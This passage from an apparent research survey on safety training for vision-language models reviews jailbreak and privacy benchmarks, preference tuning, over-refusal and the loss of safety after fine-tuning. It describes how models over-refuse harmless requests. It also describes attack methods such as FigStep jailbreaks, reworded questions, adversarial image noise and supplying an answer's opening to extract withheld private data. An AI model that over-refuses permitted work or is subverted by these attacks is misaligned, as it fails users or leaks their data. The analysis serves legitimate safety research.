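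| Robustness: out-of-distribution | 74.1 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Robustness: adversarial | 28.5 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 34.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Safety: toxicity | 58.0 | 62.2 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 71.4 |
| Safety: jailbreaking | 37.4 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| Fairness: stereotypes | 70.6 | 70.6 | 67.7 | 72.4 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
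| Fairness: bias and preference | 38.5 | 51.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 82.6 | 72.4 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Privacy: awareness | 48.3 | 50.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| Privacy: leakage | 26.8 | 64.8 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 75.2 | 99.3 | 34.8 | 58.9 |
| **Average** | **48.45** | **55.36** | **45.53** | **50.24** | **50.06** | **67.40** | **66.03** | **50.92** | **55.49** |

VLGuard has the highest average, slightly above that of Phi-3.5-Vision (66.29), the best of the released open models. VLGuard uses plain SFT on a small set of refusals. SPA-VL scored nearly as high with preference tuning on a dataset about 50 times as large.

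The hardened encoders raised adversarial robustness from 28.5 to about 75, as intended, while no other method got above 38. But scores fell by about ten points on unfamiliar kinds of image and almost nine on unaided truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to the encoders passing on less visual detail. Because an encoder can be swapped in after other training, the researchers later combined the FARE encoder with safety training on written reasoning in their own method, RESA.

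ECSO and ETA only slightly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On a test of advanced reasoning about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 61.3 alone, 61.0 with ECSO and 60.0 with ETA. Both made the model more resistant to jailbreaking, though much less than VLGuard or SPA-VL did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model limits such checks, because it has to recognise the harm and then produce a good alternative. Neither check raised the score for bias and preference, probably because few of those answers look harmful. For example, a model loses points in this benchmark for saying it prefers board games to video games, but a harm filter isn't meant to block that answer.

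### Where SPA-VL's gain comes from

SPA-VL raised the average by 17.6 points, a net gain of 176 points over the ten sub-aspects. Privacy leakage accounted for 72.5 of these points and jailbreaking for 54.5, together about 72%. Bias and preference added another 33.9. Adversarial robustness rose by only 1.1, and the two truthfulness scores fell by 6.0 and 8.1.

The three largest gains are all in sub-aspects where refusing raises the score. In the formulas that Zhang and colleagues published with the original benchmark in 2024, the privacy leakage score is entirely a refusal rate. Refusals also make up half of the jailbreaking score and two thirds of the bias and preference score. The refusal rate determines about 27% of the overall average, including its smaller shares of the toxicity and stereotype scores.

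This percentage understates the effect, because a refusal also counts as a failed attack and contains nothing toxic or stereotyped. Under the 2024 formulas, a model that declined every input would score 100 for privacy leakage, jailbreaking, and bias and preference, 75 for stereotypes and about 67 for toxicity. Even with zero for everything else, it would average about 44, less than five points below LLaVA-1.5-7B and higher than Otter (40.8) and mPLUG-Owl (39.9), two older models that do answer questions.

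Neither VLGuard nor SPA-VL produced a model like that, since both versions still answer most questions about images. But the ranking of the methods may depend on how much credit refusals get. Deng and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is both safe and helpful, so refusing more often does little to raise a model's score. A developer who wants a model that declines anything doubtful could reasonably choose VLGuard based on the MultiTrust-X scores, but someone building an assistant for the public probably shouldn't.

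### RLAIF-V and a doubtful baseline

Zhang and colleagues write that the two methods against hallucination, contrastive decoding and RLAIF-V, did not significantly improve resistance to harmful content. The table supports this for contrastive decoding but not for RLAIF-V, which raised the jailbreaking score from 37.37 to 56.39 and the privacy leakage score from 26.78 to 64.82. They may have been referring to toxicity, where RLAIF-V raised the score by only 4.2 points.

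Both truthfulness averages fell, by 3.6 and 10.0 points, although RLAIF-V is meant to improve truthfulness. The paper highlights a rise from 66.9 to 74.6 in basic recognition, so results on the other tasks in the same sub-aspect must have worsened overall.

Training RLAIF-V against invented objects also made it leak less personal data. The training rewards answers that make few claims, which may have made the model more likely to decline to answer. LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues also trained against hallucination, had a similar advantage on privacy leakage.

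Some of the apparent fall in truthfulness may be an artefact. On the misguided mistakes sub-aspect, all eight methods score 8 to 13 points below the base model, including ECSO, which rewrites only the answers it judges harmful and should hardly affect a question about an optical illusion. In a separate table, ECSO's score on one of the sub-aspect's three tasks rises from 60.0 to 61.2. If the three tasks count equally, the other two would have to fall by a combined total of about 31 points to produce its overall drop.

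The most likely explanation is that the baseline comes from an earlier round of testing. LLaVA-1.5-7B's fairness and privacy scores are identical to those from 2024, and a change in the judge or the test data since then could shift the scores of all eight methods in the same direction. The untrained model's jailbreaking scores also average 28.5 in the ablations, compared with 37.4 in the main table.

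Comparing the methods with each other avoids this problem. SPA-VL scores highest of the eight on misguided mistakes, two points above ECSO, so its fall of 8.1 points is doubtful. Its loss on inherent deficiency is easier to believe, because it scores almost four points below ECSO there. The large gains in refusal are reliable because they are much bigger than any plausible shift in the baseline.

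### Refusal examples, helpful data and the choice of loss

Zhang and colleagues then varied one part of the safety training at a time. To test the effect of refusal examples, they kept VLGuard's training settings and replaced its 2,000 safety examples with 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL, which contain fewer direct refusals:

| Task | VLGuard examples | SPA-VL preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
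| Jailbreaks written as pictures of text | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| Jailbreaks combining text and images | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| Declining to choose between pictured options | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Declining to read out private data in an image | 82.8 | 14.1 |
| Recognising what is risky in a scene | 67.3 | 76.8 |

The model trained on VLGuard refused far more often, including when it should have answered. It tended to begin with an apology even when the user only asked what was dangerous in a picture, which lowered its score for recognising risks. The model trained on SPA-VL's answers was better at recognising risks but read out most of the private data.

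Using 200, 1,000 and then 5,000 of SPA-VL's preferred answers as safety data improved performance on the refusal tasks each time but reduced truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a moderate amount.

Adding ordinary helpful examples recovers part of the loss. After training on VLGuard's safety examples alone, the score for advanced reasoning about images fell from 61.3 to 50.8. Adding 2,000 helpful examples raised it to 56.6, and adding 8,000 raised it to 59.1, but 15,000 gave no further gain. Resistance to jailbreaks that combine text and images stayed at 99.6 or above throughout. The first 2,000 examples recovered more than half of the loss, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the help from general data as limited fits the later additions better.

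The comparison most relevant to preference tuning is between SFT on SPA-VL's preferred answers and DPO on the full pairs:

| Task | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| Advanced reasoning about images | 54.7 | 52.9 |
| Jailbreaks written as pictures of text | 85.1 | 97.6 |
| Jailbreaks combining text and images | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Declining to read out private data in an image | 76.4 | 98.0 |
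| Keeping data from earlier in the conversation private | 10.3 | 100.0 |

DPO did better than SFT on every jailbreak task and much better at keeping a secret from earlier in the conversation. The rejected answers in DPO's training data may help with the secret, because SFT includes no examples of giving it away. But the two runs had different settings. Zhang and colleagues trained the SFT model themselves, for one pass through the data at a tenth of the learning rate in their other experiments, and downloaded the finished DPO model from SPA-VL. Some of the gap could come from weaker SFT training. The claim that DPO also preserves general ability better depends on small differences, and SFT did better on advanced reasoning.

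Results from text-only models provide some support. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that DPO and PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) beat SFT and other methods on safety. DPO was also among the best for factual accuracy.

### General preference data can have the opposite effect

SPA-VL's preference pairs are about safety, whereas an older experiment on text-only models used general preference data and got much worse results. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-7B on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They tested each model before training, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO, both of which started from the same SFT model.

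| Aspect | Average change | Stage responsible for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly; PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | SFT |
| Recognising immoral acts | Improved by 31% | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy leakage | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Tests after each stage show that much of the damage happened before preference tuning. SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, some of which were offensive. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of them, compared with 8.6% of the rejected answers. Preference tuning then trained the model to avoid the worse answer in each pair, which roughly cancelled the damage from SFT.

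Privacy is the exception, since PPO and DPO caused most of the increase in leakage. In this test, a user tells the model something private, asks it to keep the information secret and then asks the model to reveal it. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes a model more willing to go along with the latest request.

They similarly suggest that the stereotype results arose because the models had learned to agree with users. The scoring supports this explanation. A "yes" to a stereotyped statement counts as bias, while a "yes" to the question of whether an act is immoral counts as correct, and every act in that test was immoral. A model that said yes more often would do worse on stereotypes and better on ethics, which is the pattern in the table. The higher ethics score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

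MultiTrust takes its conversation test from the same text benchmark, DecodingTrust. The SPA-VL model refused every request in that test, whereas Li and colleagues' models leaked more after preference tuning. The models and exact prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that the content of the preference data matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO, since both algorithms increased leakage when the data rewarded compliance.

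### Preference tuning for adversarial robustness

Both answers in an ordinary preference pair belong to the same unaltered image. In AdPO, Liu and colleagues build adversarial noise into the pair instead. Their model describes a clean photograph and then an attacked copy. The description of the clean image becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and the description of the attacked one becomes the rejected answer $y_l$:

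$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w, x) - d(y_l, x')\,]\big), \qquad d(y, x) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the attacked copy, and $d$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO.

In one of their examples, LLaVA with the original encoder describes a tray with a sandwich and fries. After the attack, it describes a man on a skateboard. The loss makes the sandwich description more likely for the clean image and the skateboard description less likely for the attacked one. Liu and colleagues train only the vision encoder, using a 450-million-parameter language model to save computation, then move the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B.

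AdPO reports better results than FARE on both clean and attacked images. With AdPO's encoder, LLaVA described the attacked picture as food with a sandwich, fries and a salad. This description adds a salad, but it is closer to the picture than FARE's "A plate of food."

AdPO is weaker evidence for preference tuning than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference loss keeps performance on clean images but does not significantly improve robustness. For that they add a second term, which raises the probability of the clean description when the model sees the attacked image:

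$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x', y_w^{<t})$$

This is plain imitation, with no rejected answer. The preference loss also has a different image in each of its two terms, so the constant $Z$ does not cancel. Omitting it anyway is the same shortcut that the SymMPO study criticised in mDPO. AdPO shows that preference tuning can be part of a defence against noise, but most of the protection seems to come from training the encoder to imitate good descriptions of attacked images.

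### Whether privacy training protects the data

A perfect refusal rate on private questions could still be a bad result if the model also refuses harmless ones. *PrivMark* (2026) gives an example involving altered photographs rather than trained models. ImageProtector changes a photograph's pixels so that models decline to describe the person in it. It achieved a high refusal rate, but accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell to between 32% and 45% because the models also refused unrelated questions. *Multi-PA* (2024) accounts for this problem by also testing whether models answer harmless questions, but the leakage score in MultiTrust does not.

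One result from MultiTrust suggests that a preference-tuned model can respond to context. LLaVA-RLHF refused 27% of requests to read out private data from other people's social media pictures, and 93% when the request added that the information should be protected. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused at most 0.5% in either case. The two models differ in more than RLHF, but blanket refusal wouldn't produce the 66-point gap between LLaVA-RLHF's two refusal rates.

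Information that a model refuses to give can also remain easy to extract. In *Beyond Output Suppression*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used made-up personal data to train Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 to withhold names, addresses and contact details shown beside a face. Several methods that teach a safe replacement answer, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reduced leakage to a low rate. But almost every method lost its protection when the researchers started each answer with the first few words the model would have written before this training, then let the trained model continue.

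This can happen because the model predicts each word from the words before it. Suppose that before mitigation training, the model begins with "The email address is" 90% of the time and then gives the right address 80% of the time. Training might cut the chance of that opening to 1% by making an apology more likely. If training doesn't change what the model predicts after the opening, anyone who can supply the opening, as any user of an open model can, still gets the right address 80% of the time.

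DPO could in principle do better than SFT here, because it also lowers the probability of the rejected answer. A related method, negative preference optimization, uses only rejected answers. Cao and colleagues warn that it often damages the model's general abilities, because the loss doesn't limit how far training can lower their probability. Their own method trains the model to produce the same internal features for an image with and without the private text. This substantially reduced leakage from a supplied opening, and the models stayed competitive on general benchmarks.

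*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses a separate question, the effect of adding privacy examples to a preference dataset. Its design is suitable because it varies the amount of privacy data while keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness data fixed, but it covers only text models.

### Fairness beyond refusing to take sides

SPA-VL's large gain on bias and preference comes from a score that mostly rewards declining to state a preference. Recent studies that measure unequal treatment more directly are small, and several cover models that generate images or video.

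In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to describe 200 synthetic photographs of people, first without and then with a note that the person might have a disability. They tested nine kinds of disability. A faithful description should hardly change, since the picture was the same each time, but the descriptions often did. In their example, a person first described as working calmly at a desk was described as withdrawn and tense once the request mentioned a mental health condition.

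InternVL3-2B made such unsupported inferences in 25% of its descriptions, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so in 31%. DPO substantially reduced the problem in these two small models. Preference tuning suits this fault because a judge can see it in a single answer. Refusals complicate this measure too, since GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 2.7%, but fully or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases.

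*On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) compared preference tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on VILA-U, a model that can generate images. Fine-tuning reduced the gender bias score to 0.27, and a balanced form of preference tuning did only slightly better, reducing it to 0.25. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined four video generators and found that preference tuning can ease some ethnic imbalances but also reduce the diversity of the people shown.

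Reward models can introduce their own biases. In a study of text-only reward models, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the model that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A developer who relies on a single bias test could easily choose a biased reward model.

### Verdict by aspect

These verdicts apply only to preference tuning. They rely heavily on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, and few tests use newer models. Even *GuardAlign* (2026), an answer-time method, uses base models from 2024 or earlier. Wen and colleagues found that SPA-VL barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety scores, so the gains may not carry over to newer models.

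| Aspect | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | **Improved** for invented objects; **unchanged or worse** on broader tests | Targeted training greatly reduces invented objects. RLAIF-V and SPA-VL both lower the truthfulness averages in MultiTrust-X, though the baseline exaggerates the fall |
| Robustness to unfamiliar images | **Unchanged or slightly worse** | SPA-VL lost 0.4 points and RLAIF-V 3.3 |
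| Robustness to adversarial noise | **Little changed** by ordinary preference tuning | SPA-VL gained 1.1 points and RLAIF-V 8.9, against about 47 for a hardened encoder. AdPO improves it with the help of an imitation loss |
| Safety | **Improved**, often with more refusals of harmless requests | SPA-VL raised jailbreaking resistance from 37.4 to 91.8. VLGuard did slightly better without preference data |
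| Fairness | **Improved** at declining to take sides; equal treatment of groups **largely untested** | Refusals explain much of SPA-VL's gain. DPO reduced unsupported inferences about disability in two small models |
| Privacy | **Improved** at refusing private requests with safety data; **worse** with general data in text-only models; harmless requests **largely untested** | SPA-VL's leakage score reached 99.3, but this score counts only refusals. Awareness of what is private rose by 5.5 points |

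## Diagnostic studies of why safety training generalises poorly

After fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B resisted nearly every jailbreak in MultiTrust-X. The model may have learned to recognise danger, or just a simpler cue that happens to accompany danger in the training data. A benchmark that resembles the training data can't distinguish between these explanations, so several studies change the suspected cue, keep the request the same, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

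### Refusals tied to the wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the first words of VLGuard's questions. One common question word opens more than 80% of the harmless questions, which have ordinary answers. Another word opens only harmful questions, whose example answers are refusals. A model can therefore predict many of the refusals from the first word rather than from the user's intent.

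The researchers then reworded test questions so that they began with one of these words but asked for the same thing. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard questions, in percent:

| Version of the model | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
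| SFT on VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The figures for reworded harmful questions are inflated because the model received three rewordings of each question and one harmful answer was enough to count. With a single rewording, the SFT model gave harmful answers 24.7% of the time, which is still about 100 times its original rate. The harmless questions had only one rewording each.

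Two checks point to the opening word itself. Paraphrases without it had little effect on the SFT model. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the word inside a question, the probability of refusal moved in the expected direction. By contrast, a string of characters that they had optimised to break the original model's refusals raised the SFT model's rate of harmful answers to only 5.5%.

The main experiments cover SFT on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so they are weaker evidence about preference tuning. In SPA-VL, most questions open with the same word whether or not the answer is a refusal, so that word should be a poorer cue for refusing. Training on VLGuard does cause over-refusal in newer models. Shayegani and colleagues cite an experiment in which it raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless MOSSBench requests from 21% to 95%, though the experiment doesn't show that opening words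 were the reason.

### Unlearning instead of refusal labels

Chen and colleagues' remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. Their better-performing version, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_u}\big[\,\|M_\theta(x) - c \cdot v\|_2^2\,\big]$$

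Here $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the harmful data, $M_\theta(x)$ is the vector that the model computes for input $x$ at a chosen layer, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. Training moves the vectors for harmful inputs towards this random target, while a second loss on ordinary examples preserves the model's other abilities. The data contain no refusals, so training on them should not lead the model to associate an opening word with refusing. The other version uses negative preference optimization (NPO).

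The models unlearned with RMU and NPO were both far less sensitive to rewording than the SFT model, and RMU lowered accuracy on VQAv2 only from 78.5% to 77.0%. But the unlearned models often avoided harm by giving irrelevant answers. RMU's answers to harmful questions were irrelevant 94% of the time and refusals only 5% of the time, while NPO's were split about evenly between the two. Someone who asks about self-harm may therefore get an unrelated reply instead of a refusal or a warning. Such replies count as safe under the attack success rate, but most would probably count as failures under a measure that also requires a helpful answer, such as Deng and colleagues' joint success.

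### Test questions that give the danger away

The text of a question can also make a safety benchmark too easy. In *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers define visual leakage as a case where a judge $J$ reaches the same verdict on a harmful pair with or without the image:

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

$T$ is the text and $I$ is the image. If a picture of an online casino comes with a question about setting up an illegal gambling site, the model can refuse based on the text alone.

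Hu and colleagues ran a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision, on four benchmarks. In each, the classifier judged fewer than 1% of the image-text pairs to be harmful with the image but safe without it. Ji and colleagues found that this classifier makes many mistakes on images, so it may have missed some visual dangers. A training experiment gives better evidence, because safety training on text alone should do poorly on the older benchmarks if they required an understanding of images.

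To compare, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the danger is in the picture. One pair shows drugs and syringes and asks about getting fast results with "this equipment". The table gives the share of safe responses, in percent, on VLSBench and on SafeBench, an older benchmark with leakage:

| Safety training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: SafeBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B: VLSBench | Qwen2-VL-7B: SafeBench | Qwen2-VL-7B: VLSBench |
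|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 6.6 | 87.2 | 13.8 |
| SFT, text only | 96.4 | 14.0 | 98.8 | 67.4 |
| SFT, images and text | 99.2 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 78.4 |
| DPO, images and text | 96.6 | 27.0 | 98.6 | Not reported |

Text-only training brought models close to the maximum score on SafeBench, so a high score on that benchmark is little evidence that a model can recognise danger in images. On VLSBench, training with images worked better for both models, and Hu and colleagues conclude that multimodal training is preferable when the text does not reveal the danger. Yet text-only training still raised Qwen2-VL's score by 54 points, compared with 65 for training with images. Either the model's caution carried over from text to images, or it became more cautious about everything.

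VLSBench can't be used to tell whether a model recognises danger or is only cautious, because it has no harmless image-text pairs on which a cautious model would lose points. In a check on 200 questions, withholding the image raised untrained Qwen2-VL's share of safe responses from 16.0% to 29.5%. The model could not have seen the danger, so it probably refused because the image was missing. The same change lowered InternVL2.5-8B's share from 17.0% to 12.5%. The released models in the main test date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, responded safely to 49.8% of the pairs.

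### Blank pictures

More recent models can also react to a picture that contains nothing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same questions with and without a blank white image. They used 100 harmless questions that sound risky and 100 harmful ones. The results are in percent:

| Model | Harmless questions refused: text only → blank image | Harmful requests answered: text only → blank image |
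|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

On clearly neutral instructions, refusals rose by at most two points in three of the four models. The image therefore seems to lower the threshold for refusing sensitive questions, such as those about privacy or self-harm, without making the models more likely to refuse in general. A black image raised Flash-Lite's refusals by 22 points compared with a white one. Even if people attach pictures more often to risky requests, that would not justify a difference based on the colour of a blank image. Telling the three affected models to ignore the picture removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

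The effect also varies between open models: it was about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and close to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding irrelevant text of the same length did not raise Qwen3-VL's refusals, which rules out longer input as the cause. In Pixtral 12B, however, the blank image raised the success rate of harmful requests from 48% to 81%. The older models tested in MultiTrust also tended to refuse less when an irrelevant image was attached, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

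Zhang and colleagues varied the input and showed that attaching an image changes refusals. Because they compared only finished models, they couldn't determine which stage of training created this sensitivity.

### Refusing without finding the hazard

A model can refuse a dangerous request but misidentify the danger. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) therefore scores refusal and hazard identification separately, using requests whose safety depends on the scene. Putting the items on a counter into a glass jar is harmless if they are sweets, but dangerous if they are detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children. A model that refuses because the glass might break scores for refusal but not for grounded safety, which requires naming the real hazard. A third score counts refusals in safe scenes.

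Hinojosa and colleagues drew coloured circles on the images without changing the scene. Zhang and colleagues report that models in these tests refused 73.1% of the time with a red circle and 41.8% with a white one around the same region. Since only the colour changed, the models must have been responding partly to its association with danger. Using a second model to find and circle hazards improved safety only a little, but misleading circles reliably caused needless refusals. The tests cover open models, and the SAVeS images are synthetic.

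Refusals can also hide what a model has seen. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision ordinary questions about photographs, then repeated the questions with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On VQAv2, the abstention rate rose from zero to 32% for Qwen3-VL and 13% for LLaVA.

To check whether the models still used the picture, Gupta and Chakraborty corrupted it and measured the change in the score of the answer's first token. The score changed even when the model abstained. This shows that the abstention depended on the image, but not that the model knew the answer. For that, they changed the model's internal state. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for abstentions and for answers, and subtracted the difference from the current vector $h_l$:

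$$h_l' = h_l - \alpha\,(\mu_l^{\text{abstain}} - \mu_l^{\text{answer}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, Qwen3-VL's abstentions on VQAv2 fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%, so the model could have correctly answered most of the questions it had abstained on. But on POPE's yes/no questions, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing. The paper's claim that models can identify the answer but abstain therefore holds for VQAv2 but is doubtful for POPE. An instruction caused the model's caution in this experiment, so the results don't show that safety training suppresses the use of visual information.

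### Refusals that do not carry over to locations

Shayegani and colleagues did change the training. Their earlier comparison had found that models refuse far less often when a harmful question asks for a point or a box on the image. They suspected that safety data teach models to refuse only in written answers, and tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures. These are the refusal rates in percent, with direct harm as the harmful category:

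| Form of the safety data | Harmful requests for a location | Harmful requests for a text answer | Harmless MOSSBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.7 | 78.0 | 15.3 |
| Text answers only | 1.8 | 86.5 | 27.3 |
| Locations only | 94.2 | 95.6 | 55.0 |
| Both | 96.5 | 92.9 | 24.7 |

Teaching the model to refuse in text made it less likely to refuse to give an object's location, probably because the training mixture still included 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects, which rewarded the model for always giving coordinates. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since this mixture had 20 refusals, all in text, while the mixture with only location refusals had 100. But 20 were enough to raise refusals in text, so the small number alone doesn't explain why refusing didn't carry over to locations.

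Training on the full mixture also made the model refuse more often in a category the training data did not include, physical dangers around robots. The rate at which it refused to give locations in that category rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. Its success rate at locating objects barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.4%.

Another model in the study, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the BBQ-V stereotype questions, the reasoning favoured refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked a person or object in more than 99% of cases. *Compositional Unalignment* lists several other recent studies that find a similar gap between what a model represents internally and what it does.

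### Losing safety in later training

Even effective safety training can weaken when a developer adapts the model to a new task. Gulati and Raval (2026) tested an extreme case in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They took Gemma3-4B, whose original training included rewards for safety, and fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about faces. Then they asked it unrelated questions, 250 with everyday photographs and 150 with text alone. An AI judge scored three answers to each question for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the highest score.

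The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with photographs and reached 41.2 on text alone. Gulati and Raval used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and the damage grew with the size of the matrices. With the smallest matrices, the model scored 39.1 on questions with photographs but 1.2 on text, so a developer who tested only text would have seen almost no damage.

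The gap between photographs and text may be partly an artefact of the evaluation. The two sets contain different questions, and the judge's instructions count misdescribing a picture as misalignment. In one case, the judge gave 95 to an answer that described skydiving when the picture showed none. The paper also reports the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a mixture with just 10% harmful examples and for the smallest matrices with fully harmful data, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

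Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting a "misalignment" direction from the model's internal vectors lowered it to 50.4 at best, and neither method restored the original behaviour.

Later training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews studies of text-only models in which ordinary instruction data had this effect. Proposed reasons include that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the model's parameters. The first reason would also fit Cao and colleagues' finding that supplying the start of an answer made private data easy to extract. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same loss of safety in models that process sound.

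### Poor data, mismatched representations or weak perception?

Poor training data explain the failures on reworded questions and on requests for a location. The most direct evidence comes from Shayegani and colleagues, who changed the form of the safety data and found that refusals changed too. Chen and colleagues showed that the model relies on the cue by rewording test questions, but their evidence that the cue came from VLGuard is a correlation in the dataset. Unlearning can't confirm that source because it removes the refusal labels altogether. A better test would balance the opening words in VLGuard and train again. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that richer data can improve safety without the usual loss of general performance. Its examples both use several images and explain what is in them, so the results don't show which change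 helped.

A rival explanation is that image vectors differ too much from the text vectors on which the language model learned to refuse. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of this gap and the rate of unsafe answers. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance almost one time in five. They then reduced the gap directly, by adding the average squared distance between image vectors $f^v$ and text vectors $f^t$ to the loss while the projector was learning:

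$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\big\|f_a^v - f_b^t\big\|_2^2$$

This cut LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate by up to 16.3% without any safety data. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that shifting a finished model's internal vectors back towards those for text also restored much of its safety. In both experiments, changing the suspected cause made the models behave more safely, so the gap probably matters in older late-fusion models. But it can't explain why rewording the question or asking for a box overcomes a refusal when the image stays the same, or why a blank image makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL refuse more.

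Weak perception could explain some results on hidden dangers. After SFT on images and text, Qwen2-VL-7B responded safely to 78.4% of VLSBench and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 21.3%, although the two also differ in their language models. LLaVA seems to detect more danger than its usual answers suggest, since a safety prompt raised its share of safe responses from 6.6% to 44.5% on a sample of 500 pairs. Some of those responses may be indiscriminate warnings. Weak perception is harder to reconcile with the results of Shayegani and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL with its vision encoder and projector frozen. The language model received the same visual information as before, but its refusals of harmful requests for a location rose from 9.7% to 96.5%.

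## Experiments with chain-of-thought reasoning

A multimodal model might detect dangers it would otherwise miss if, before answering, it writes a chain of thought, which is text that works through what a picture shows and what could go wrong. Most multimodal models that write chains of thought learned to do so for mathematics problems and visual puzzles, and that training usually made them easier to jailbreak. Training a model to reason about risk does make it safer, although much of the gain comes from the example answers in the training data.

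### Reasoning trained for general ability

*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on five benchmarks. Two, SIUO and MSSBench, test for implicit risks. The other three, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreaKV, consist of jailbreaks. FigStep shows the model a picture of a harmful heading above an empty numbered list and asks it to fill in the items. JailBreaKV tests whether jailbreaks written for text-only models also work on multimodal ones.

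Seven of the models have a known base model, so Lou and colleagues could compare each one before and after reasoning training. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 11.53 percentage points more often after the training.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Change in attack success (average of three tests) | Change in safe answers on SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama 3.2-Vision-11B | +30.2 | −10.2 |
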